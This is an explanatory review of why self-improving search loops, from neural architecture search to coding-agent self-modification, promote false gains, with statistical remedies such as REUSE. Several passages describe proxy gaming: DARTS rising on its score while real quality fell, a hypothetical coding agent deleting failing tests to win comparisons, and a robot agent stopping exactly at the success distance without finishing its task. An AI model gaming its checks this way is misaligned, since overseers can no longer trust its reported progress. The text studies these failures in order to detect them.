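Like Krcah's repair for his jumping creatures, a cap on skip connections rules out one trick and leaves others available. It would not have addressed the noise operation. A cap can be reasonable when a designer knows from experience how many skip connections a good network needs, but it then relies on the designer's knowledge and leaves the score as misleading as before.

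### How well shared weights rank designs

DARTS never ranks separate designs during its search, but many other methods do, and they depend on the shared weights to get the order right. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

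A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the estimate puts a random pair in the right order with probability (1 + τ)/2.

The researchers first tested 32 recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. They trained each network ten times to establish its true quality, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours in total. Then they trained shared weights ten times and compared the resulting rankings with the true one. The average rank correlation (τ) was −0.004, so the shared weights ranked the networks no better than chance. For image networks, they used an existing table of fully trained designs. The average τ was 0.441 for cells with three nodes but only 0.195 for cells with seven, which means the shared weights ordered about 60% of the seven-node pairs correctly.

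They then reran ENAS and another method, NAO, on the seven-node space, scoring architectures by their true accuracies from the table instead of by shared-weight estimates.

| Method | Chance of beating random search, with shared weights | Chance with true accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 7% | 90% |
| NAO | 62% | 92% |

The proposers found strong designs once they had reliable scores, which is unusually clear evidence that the problem was in the evaluator.

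Some of these problems were avoidable. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages collected during training. In a shared network, those averages come from thousands of different designs and are wrong for any particular one. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reports that recalculating them for each design before scoring it raised the average rank correlation by 270%. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) describes a careful implementation, TuNAS, that clearly beat random search on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and did so by a wider margin in larger search spaces. Weight sharing can therefore work, but researchers can't assume it will in a new search space without checking.

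### Retraining the finalists

Most searches train their best few designs from scratch before choosing one, so the final choice doesn't depend on borrowed weights. This is why DARTS's published error rates come from networks trained from scratch.

But the retraining has to be long enough. Liu and colleagues picked the best of four DARTS designs after 100 epochs of retraining. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the procedure, the design that led after 100 epochs came last after 600, and the eventual winner had been third. Retraining also can't recover good designs that the search has discarded. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the design ranked first using shared weights was actually between 15th and 19th. Retraining the top three gave a slightly better result but took more computation. In Dong and Yang's experiment, all three DARTS runs produced the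 same useless cell, so retraining could only have confirmed that it was bad.

### Random search as a baseline

A search can also produce excellent networks whose quality owes little to the search method. Liu and colleagues' random baseline chose the best of only 24 designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. With early stopping for weak designs, random search examined over 700 designs and reached an average error of 3.03% on CIFAR-10. With shared weights, it reached 2.85%, close to the 2.78% they got when they ran DARTS.

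On Penn Treebank, a standard set of text for language models, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with the published DARTS result of 55.7. Perplexity measures roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Repeating the random search with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices, gave 56.5. The two methods were about equal, and luck could decide which came out ahead.

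*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each combination, it compared eight designs found by the search with eight random designs from the same search space, all trained in the same way. The searched designs performed worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons.

This is because people had already put most of the good ideas into the search space and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and the designs' accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. Better training methods added over three percentage points, while the best search method gained 0.69 points over random designs. When accuracies are this close, even full training ranks designs unreliably. Yang and colleagues trained the same 32 designs twice with different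 random seeds, and the τ between the two rankings was only 0.48.

Random baselines take little compute and reveal when a search is adding nothing, though they can't repair a faulty score. Complete tables such as NAS-Bench-201 are more informative because they give the true rank of any design a search selects. But a table can cover only a small search space, with every design trained by one fixed recipe. Dong and Yang also found that accuracies on different image datasets agreed much less well among the best designs than among designs in general.

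### Exploitation or estimation error

The rankings were wrong simply because of estimation error. Scores based on reused weights overrated some designs and underrated others, so a search that relied on those scores chose poorly.

Random error alone wouldn't explain the collapse of DARTS. In the space with 81 designs, random search with shared weights stayed at roughly the same quality throughout, while DARTS improved and then declined. DARTS was following the slope of its score, which led away from good designs. When Dong and Yang improved the measurement by changing how the batch-normalisation layers worked, random search with shared weights rose from 84.07% to 87.66%, but DARTS stayed at 54.30%.

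This fits the definition of reward hacking, since the proxy rose without a matching gain in the goal, and it is a good example of extremal Goodhart. Zela and colleagues call it overfitting to the validation data, which describes the same events in statistical terms. DARTS never changed its data or its error formula, so this wasn't tampering. But the evaluator was partly inside the loop, because DARTS trained the large network that scored its designs, and the current α values shaped that training.

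### Architecture search by language-model agents

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 and 2026, language models began to run architecture searches by reading papers, proposing designs and writing the code for them. Several of these systems train every candidate separately, which avoids the problem of shared weights, and save money by using small candidates or short training runs. However, a ranking of small networks may not hold for large ones.

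In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) try to deal with this in Genesys, a system that designs new kinds of language model. Genesys tests designs at increasing sizes, from 14 million to 350 million parameters, and lets fewer through at each stage. It trained and tested 1,062 designs, and the best beat well-known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks. Testing at several sizes can catch a design that works only when small, but a design that works only when large still fails at the first stage.

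Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that a system called ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments in search of faster versions of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. They describe 105 of the designs it found as state of the art. The earlier comparisons with random search suggest some caution about counts like this, because many random variations on a strong starting design may also be strong.

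*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an agent behaves in such a loop. One agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours, to improve an unusual type of image network. It changed one thing at a time and kept a change only if the new network was more accurate than the best one so far. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 27 percentage points, and the first accepted change accounted for four fifths of that gain.

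The agent stalled after its early successes, with only six of its next 29 ideas passing, for an average gain of 0.17 points. Yang and colleagues found that changing only the random seed altered a design's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. Their networks were of a different type, but some of the agent's small gains may well have been false promotions. The research brief had suggested checking results with several seeds, but the agent never proposed doing so.

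Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to the acceptance rule, which kept only immediate improvements. Such a rule turns any proposer into a hill-climber, and the agent never went back to an abandoned design to try a different direction. Late in the project, the agent repeatedly recommended in its notes moving to "a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small change to the same design.

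Several choices that had helped on the small task hurt performance on a larger one. The figures below are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Change to the training recipe | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Blend pairs of training images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Soften the target labels | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Stop switching off parts of the network at random | +0.46 | −0.60 |

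The agent carried its old settings over to the larger task and retested them only after the researchers told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each change passed and automatically retesting the most important changes when those conditions no longer hold, but they haven't yet tried this.

On ImageNet, only two of the agent's 18 ideas passed. The final champion reached 77.91%, up from 77.65% for the starting design, but it had 20% more parameters. The team chose not to confirm the gain with the longer training run they had given the starting design. All of these results come from one run of one agent, so they can't show how common these problems are.

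Although agents can write any code, they may still search a fairly narrow range of designs. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that their proposals are often biased towards a few patterns from their training data. In its own system, an algorithm chooses the direction of the search and the language model fills in the details. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model first designs a network and marks out interchangeable parts, and a conventional search then looks for the best combination. Sampling designs from the language model brought quick gains that soon levelled off, and the conventional search improved on them. Separate controls showed that most of the gain came from the architecture and not from the training recipe, a distinction that many of the earlier searches had left unclear.

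## Choosing winners by noisy scores on a reused benchmark

Some of the gains that Safdar and Saadeldin's architecture agent kept were no bigger than the differences a new random seed can make. Because of such luck, a self-grading loop can appear to improve steadily even if its benchmark has no flaw. Shared-weight scores of network designs had systematic errors, but a loop can also go wrong when the errors are random and the scores are right on average.

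### How luck can look like progress

Suppose a loop tests 50 candidates on 200 tasks each, and every candidate would pass 50% of such tasks in the long run. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The loop keeps the top scorer. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 58% and look 8 points better than it is. A common approximation for n candidates is

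winner's average excess ≈ σ × √(2 ln n)

For 50 candidates the formula gives 9.9 points, which is too high because the formula is accurate only when n is very large. It still shows that the excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Testing 5,000 candidates instead of 50 would raise the excess by only about half. Using four times as many tasks would halve the excess, because σ would halve.

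Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one then usually gets the highest estimate. In their *Correction to* that paper (2007), Smith and Winkler fixed a simulation error that had overstated this decrease. With true values one standard deviation apart, they reported an average disappointment of 0.54 instead of the original 0.22.

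Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisy. Suppose past experience suggests that candidates' true pass rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A score of 58% on 200 tasks then implies a true rate of about 52%. This works only if the designer knows roughly how much candidates differ, which is hard when the proposer keeps changing.

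Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens over a whole run in which no proposal is ever better than the starting system. The loop accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the incumbent's recorded score. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the next has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. After N proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is therefore

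1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For 99 proposals, this comes to 4.2 accepted changes and a reported gain of 2.51σ, or almost 9 points on the 200-task benchmark. The progress chart would show about four steps up and none down, while a fresh test would show no gain on average.

An incumbent with a lucky score also blocks real improvements. If the incumbent's true rate is 50% but its recorded score is 58%, a candidate with a true rate of 54% will beat that score only about one time in eight.

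These calculations assume that the candidates' errors are independent. In a real loop, candidates often share most of their code and are tested on the same tasks, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together, and the spurious gain is smaller. If the errors were identical, the loop in this example would accept no candidates.

### Selection, repetition and adaptation

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources: within-round selection, repeated testing and adaptive dependence. The 50-candidate example illustrates within-round selection, in which the best of several scores is usually a lucky one.

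Repeated testing can promote useless candidates even when each round has only one candidate. If a test passes a useless candidate 5% of the time, 100 rounds of useless candidates will produce five false promotions on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne, where one colour will appear to be linked if enough colours are tested. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It can also correct for selection within a round if every candidate is counted as a test.

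Adaptive dependence arises when scores on the test tasks influence later candidates, which are then tested on the same tasks. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 200 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 54%. The participant can do better by taking the hundred or so sets that scored above 50% and submitting their majority answer to each question. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The new entry will score about 60%, although the participant knows nothing about the subject. A language model that reads its past scores and combines the changes that seemed to help may inflate its score in a similar way, without any intention to cheat.

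### Two earlier answers

In 2015, two groups with an overlapping membership found ways to reuse test data by revealing less about it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, considered contests like those on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their mechanism handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
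2. If it is lower than the participant's best published rate by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

With a step of one point and a previous best of 30%, an error rate of 29.4% appears as 30%, and 28.2% appears as 28%. The voting trick no longer works well because most random submissions receive the same published score.

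The proof counts the possible sequences of published scores. An error rate that falls by about a point at a time can fall only about 100 times, so relatively few sequences are possible, however many entries someone submits. For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's largest error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Under Kaggle's method, the largest error can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt attacked both leaderboards with submissions designed to maximize bias. Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. But on the real entries from one Kaggle contest, little overfitting had occurred and the two methods gave very similar rankings.

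The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel branches of a self-improvement search could cause the same problem if each received its own feedback and shared what it learned with the others.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a method for data analysis in general. An analyst works freely on training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm. If a result is about the same on both sets, the algorithm confirms it. If the two disagree, the algorithm returns a value with random noise added. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst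 doesn't overfit too often.

Dwork and colleagues also gave a simpler argument that works without added noise. If everything the analyst has learned from the held-out data fits into k bits, the analysis could have gone at most 2ᵏ ways, and a test strict enough to account for all of them remains valid.

### How REUSE decides on a promotion

REUSE, a method that Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this counting argument to self-improvement. In each round, the proposer suggests K candidates. It has unlimited access to a separate development set, but after evaluation it is told only which candidate, if any, was promoted. AIDE², a system that rewrites research agents, also relies on private grading.

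REUSE runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same evaluation tasks and applies a sign test. The test ignores tasks that both pass or both fail. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it should win at most half of the remaining M tasks on average. If it wins n₊ of them, the test computes

p-value = probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin

A candidate that wins 60 out of 100 has a p-value of 0.028, which would pass an ordinary 5% test, but REUSE requires 67 out of 100 in round 1 with eight candidates.

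The strictness comes from an error budget. A designer chooses α, the permitted probability of making any false promotion in the entire run. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison receives the share

δ = α × w_t × v_p / [C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

w_t = 1/[t(t+1)]

v_p = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier t−1 rounds ended in a promotion. The weights w and v spread the budget over rounds and promotion counts, and each set of weights sums to at most 1. The sign test uses half of δ, and a lower bound on how much the candidate improved uses the other half.

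This covers adaptation because, once the proposer's random seed and development data are fixed, we could in principle list what it would propose after every possible sequence of promotion decisions. The list doesn't depend on the evaluation tasks, so every comparison in it is a valid sign test. For example, with eight candidates per round, there are 16 possible histories with exactly one promotion before round 3, since any of eight candidates could have won in either of the first two rounds. Each history leads to eight new comparisons, for a total of 128, and the formula divides that part of the budget by 2 × 8² = 128. The error probabilities over all rounds and histories add up to at most α. The real run follows one of these histories, so the guarantee applies whichever one it is.

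### The price of the guarantee

A smaller δ means that a candidate needs a larger real improvement to pass. Sun and colleagues derive an approximate limit on what the test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gain ≈ √(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of evaluation tasks, and d is the share of those tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results. The table uses α = 0.05, K = 8 and d = 10%.

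| | Round 1, no promotions | Round 100, after five promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1 | 2.3 trillion |
| Error share δ | 0.0016 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 tasks | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | 2.7 points | 6.9 points |

The detectable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of histories. Still, REUSE would usually reject a real 2-point improvement in round 100, even with 10,000 tasks. The test gets stricter as the search goes on, while improvements often get smaller. A Bonferroni correction for 200 rounds of eight candidates would require a gain of only about 1.3 points in every round, but it doesn't account for adaptation.

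This problem is partly unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove, for a class of threshold rules, that a proposer that sees only promotion decisions can still defeat a threshold that rises too slowly. The proposer attaches random features to small real improvements and records which features help them get promoted. It then combines those features into a candidate that passes the test but has no real advantage.

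### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared eight promotion methods on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that learns to make these predictions. They ran each method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 other examples that no method could use.

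Five of the methods promoted the candidate with the largest gain on the evaluation set. Four of these imitated existing systems. The SICA-style method also showed the proposer the best earlier versions, and the DGM-style, Elite and Niche-elite methods differed in how they chose which earlier version to edit. The PACE-style method tested each candidate separately at the 5% significance level, and the Bonferroni-style method divided the 5% among all 1,600 possible comparisons. Reported gains are percentage points of accuracy on the 50,000 separate examples.

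| Method | False / all promotions, 2,000 examples | True gain | False / all promotions, 10,000 examples | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 72 / 370 | 6.36 | 62 / 376 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 34 / 193 | 3.89 | 18 / 217 | 4.03 |
| Elite | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 71 / 370 | 6.46 | 44 / 373 | 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
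| Bonferroni-style | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

Elite with 2,000 examples had the highest false-promotion rate, 20.7%. Neither REUSE nor the Bonferroni-style method made any false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. A simple 5% test for each candidate already prevented most of the errors.

REUSE's high gain with 2,000 examples is probably also due in large part to screening candidates on 20,000 development examples first and testing few of them on the evaluation set. In a follow-up experiment, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run, and fewer tests mean fewer possible histories. If REUSE submits a single candidate as its fourth test after two promotions, the same formula with the same 10% disagreement gives a smallest detectable gain of about 3.2 points on 2,000 tasks. A variant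 that tested a candidate in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, compared with 97 for the main version.

The final test is still useful after screening, though. In another set of ten runs, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening so that bad candidates would get through. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent. Without the final test, the loop made six false promotions.

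The false promotions did little damage. Best of eight made 75 of them with 2,000 examples and still finished level with REUSE. The evaluation set overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points, much less than the worst-case theory allows. Sun and colleagues note that other studies of reused benchmarks have also often found less overfitting than the theory predicts. On this task, the main advantage of REUSE was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped. It also provided a guaranteed minimum for the total gain, which averaged 3.10 points with 2,000 examples and 5.33 with 10,000. Covertype is a simple classification task with a limited set of possible changes, and Sun and colleagues have not yet tried REUSE on coding agents.

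The guarantee also depends on two assumptions that are easy to violate. First, the evaluation tasks must be a random sample that was not used in development, which rules out a public benchmark that the language model may have seen in training. Second, the proposer must receive no information from the evaluation except the promotion decisions. Giving it an error log would violate this assumption, and so would having an engineer adjust the instructions after looking at the scores.

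### How often researchers check

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how researchers support claims of recursive self-improvement. They searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 114 with a working loop and an experiment. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

| Practice | Share of the 90 studies |
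|---|---|
| Tested the result on tasks not used for any selection | 60% |
| Compared with another method on an equal budget | 37% |
| Ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results | 22% |
| Allowed for noise when deciding on promotions | 19% |
| Ran a control with useless feedback or random acceptance | 19% |

A study that claimed only that its final system was better could skip some of these checks. But 26 studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had improved, and only four of them tested this directly by running an earlier and a later version of the procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

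The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant classified most of the papers, and it too readily counted test tasks as separate. In a random sample that people checked, 45% of the studies that called their systems recursive self-improvement used separate tasks and 14% tested repeated runs.

A few studies measured the optimizer's curse in their own results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, which retested 23 of its best candidates with new random seeds. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so overfitting to the 60 tasks may explain only part of the gap.

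### A precise measure of the wrong thing

None of these methods helps if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. REUSE guarantees that a promoted candidate would score higher on average over an unlimited supply of similar tasks graded in the same way. In the drift notation, it makes S more reliable but does not change the gap between S and V. If a coding agent learned to delete failing tests, it would win nearly every task on which it and the incumbent differed. The sign test would then promote it with very high confidence, and adding more tasks would increase that confidence.

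Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted a new skill only after replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a trial on a held-out task. But the loop counted an object as reached whenever the robot came within a certain distance of it, and the agent learned to stop at exactly that distance. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn.

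## Judging a change by its immediate effect

A loop can measure the right thing and still choose badly because it measures too soon. This happens with changes to how a system learns, which help mainly by making later changes more effective. Suppose change P raises a coding agent's success rate by 3 points immediately, and each later change adds half a point. Change Q adds nothing at first but helps the agent find its own faults, so each later change adds a full point. A rule that compares only the immediate gains will accept P, even though Q catches up after six later changes and leads by 10 points to 8 after ten.

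### Step sizes that evolve

The problem is easiest to see in evolutionary algorithms that adjust their own step size. When such an algorithm optimizes continuous variables, it creates each child by copying its parent and adding random amounts to the values. The step size, σ, sets how large those amounts typically are. Large steps can reach distant solutions and small ones are better for fine adjustment, so no single step size suits the whole search.

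In the 1970s Ingo Rechenberg proposed enlarging the steps when more than a fifth of recent children were improvements, and shrinking them when fewer were. Hans-Paul Schwefel instead let σ evolve. Each candidate carries its own step size, and its child first receives a slightly different one:

σ′ = σ × exp(τ × N(0,1))

N(0,1) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.2, about two thirds of children have a step size between 82% and 122% of their parent's. A step size spreads only if the children it produces score well, because the fitness function doesn't score σ directly.

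Judging a change by its immediate effect favours small steps near a local peak. Suppose a candidate sits on top of a hill, fitness falls by the square of the distance from the top, and a higher hill begins 5 units to the right. If mutations have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1, a child typically loses 0.01 in fitness. With σ = 2, it typically loses 4 but has a 0.6% chance of reaching the higher hill, which a child with σ = 0.1 will practically never reach. In most generations no child gets there, so the children with small steps are selected and pass on their step size.

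Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved that a search can get stuck like this forever. His algorithm makes one child at a time and keeps it only if it is better than its parent. It multiplies the step size by a factor above 1 after a success and below 1 after a failure. At a local optimum, every attempt fails until a step lands in a better region, so the step size keeps shrinking, and so does the chance of escaping. If the chances on successive attempts were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, they would add up to 20%, so the search would stay stuck forever with a probability of at least 80%. With normally distributed steps, the chances eventually fall much faster than that.

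The proof covers rules like Rechenberg's but not Schwefel's random update, though Rudolph saw no obvious reason why other versions should be safe. Schwefel's update can also stall in a different way. Omeradzic and Beyer found in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies* that σ could settle at a steady level that prevented convergence on a test function with many local optima. They traced this to a bias in the random draw.

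Shrinking the steps slowly enough guarantees an escape but makes the search very slow. Rudolph thought it might be better to add one more child per generation, drawn from a fixed distribution that selection can't alter, though he didn't know whether this would help in practice. However, Dang and Lehre proved that self-adaptation can tune mutation rates well in at least one discrete setting.

### Digital organisms that stopped exploring

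*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) measured how far evolved mutation rates fall short of the optimal long-term rate. The study used digital organisms like Ofria's, each with 100 instructions, in populations of 3,600.

The team first fixed the mutation rate at each of 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, and ran each one 50 times for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6. Then they let the rate evolve by a random rule much like Schwefel's, starting either above or below the best value.

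| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (log₁₀) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

In populations that started at a rate of 10, the rate fell past the best value without settling there. Populations that started at 0.001 never came within a factor of 100 of that value.

The fitness values were accurate, but which mutation rate looked best depended on when the researchers measured fitness. The lowest rate was best before generation 50, 2.2 was best from then until about generation 230, and 4.6 was best after that. Clune and colleagues also had organisms with the 4.6 rate compete directly against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, before the higher rate's advantage could appear, although they could never improve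 again.

The damage depended on how long a population had to wait for a useful mutation. On simple artificial landscapes with no valleys between peaks, or only narrow ones, evolved mutation rates came close to the best rate. With wide valleys, they fell far below it. On one wide-valley landscape, the best rate was 0.24, and it took over the population in 149 of 250 contests against a rate of 0.06. It took over 242 times when a single organism with the better rate started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait. Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate will often beat one that evolves on complex problems, although someone still has to find the right value.

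### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's answer in the 1990s was to keep judging a change for as long as it stays in force. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner with a single life and a clock that never resets. Before each change, the learner saves whatever it is about to overwrite. At each checkpoint, the surviving changes must satisfy

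R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tₖ)]/(t − tₖ)

R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁ to tₖ are the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. The average reward per unit of time since each change, including time spent on learning, has to be higher than the average since the change before it. If the newest change fails this comparison, the learner undoes it by restoring what it had saved, then tests the next newest, and so on.

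Suppose a learner made changes A, B and C at times 100, 200 and 300, when its total reward was 10, 30 and 60. At time 400 the total is 64.

| Counting from | Reward since | Time since | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 64 | 400 | 0.160 |
| Change A | 54 | 300 | 0.180 |
| Change B | 34 | 200 | 0.170 |
| Change C | 4 | 100 | 0.040 |

The algorithm removes C first, because 0.040 is less than 0.170. It then removes B, because 0.170 is less than 0.180, and keeps A, because 0.180 is more than 0.160. A checkpoint at time 300 would have kept B, which had just brought in 30 units of reward, the best stretch so far. The algorithm removes B because it also counts what came after when it evaluates B. That may be right, if B led the learner towards C, or it may be bad luck.

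In the main experiment, a learner searched for programs that would steer it to goals in a maze. Whenever a program worked, the learner made that program's instructions more likely in later searches. It began with four goals and received another after every ten rounds, up to seven. Over the whole run, it needed about 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 0.87 million with it, using the best learning rate for each. The learner kept 63 changes with the algorithm and accumulated 996 without it.

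One rollback in this experiment fixed the kind of problem the algorithm was designed to handle. After finding the fifth goal, the learner became strongly biased towards the shortest program that reached it. This bias helped it reach that goal again but made the program for the sixth goal harder to find. As time passed with too little new reward, the algorithm undid the changes that had caused the bias, and the learner found the sixth goal only after that. In the first round with six goals, the learner needed 85,000 steps, compared with 192,000 without rollbacks.

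The algorithm therefore removes credit for quick gains that slow the learner down later, and for changes that take more time than they are worth. But it can't distinguish a useful change from a useless one made just before it. Suppose a learner earns 0.1 per unit of time, makes a useless change at time 100 and a good one at time 200, and then earns 0.3. At time 300 the average is 0.167 since the start, 0.2 since the useless change and 0.3 since the good one. Because the average rises with each later starting point, both changes survive. A useless change would also survive if the tasks got easier after it. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that each check rests on a single experience, since the learner can't repeat the same period without the change.

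In another version, the learner could also change how it changed itself. It made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived. But this learner had some influence over when its checks took place, because a check came only after it had ended a series of self-modifications and then received five non-zero rewards. A change that stopped the rewards would also have postponed the check. Every instruction kept a small minimum probability, so checks were unlikely to be blocked permanently.

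### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A coding agent is a set of files, so a search can copy it, change the copies in different ways and follow several lines of descent at once. The search must then choose which agent to modify next. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, picks the one with the best benchmark score so far. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) also favours high scorers, on the grounds that self-improvement is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) does much the same, but gives less weight to agents that already have many children.

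Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that reasoning in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each search finished, they compared the rating the search had given each agent with the best success rate among that agent's descendants. They did this on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in open-source software, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

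| How the search rated an agent | Correlation, SWE-bench Verified | Correlation, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, pooled score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score was a weak guide to its descendants. The pooled score in the last row is

pooled score = S/(S + F)

where S and F are the numbers of tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed and failed. (The biologist Julian Huxley called an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, hence half of the name. The other half comes from *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite helps.) To avoid predicting a result from itself, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant.

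These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without that weighting, the gap on SWE-bench Verified nearly closes, with 0.51 for the pooled score and 0.44 for SICA. Each row also comes from a different search tree.

A small family tree shows how the two criteria can conflict. The original agent has two children, A and B, and each of them has two children. Every agent has taken 20 tests.

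| Agent | Own score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/20 = 40% | 81/140 = 58% |
| A | 16/20 = 80% | 33/60 = 55% |
| A1, child of A | 9/20 = 45% | 45% |
| A2, child of A | 8/20 = 40% | 40% |
| B | 11/20 = 55% | 40/60 = 67% |
| B1, child of B | 14/20 = 70% | 70% |
| B2, child of B | 15/20 = 75% | 75% |

A search that ranks agents by their own scores modifies A again, although both of A's children were much worse. A search that uses pooled scores ranks A fifth and modifies B2 next. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds some randomness to this choice. It draws a number for each agent from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is centred close to the agent's pooled score and narrows as tests accumulate. The machine also makes the draws less random as the budget runs out.

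*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) reports on a search for better programs that began with four. One of the four scored 17.83, higher than two of the others, but its three descendants scored only 17.47, 17.47 and 28.74. Descendants of the other starting programs eventually passed 92, and the search moved its budget to them.

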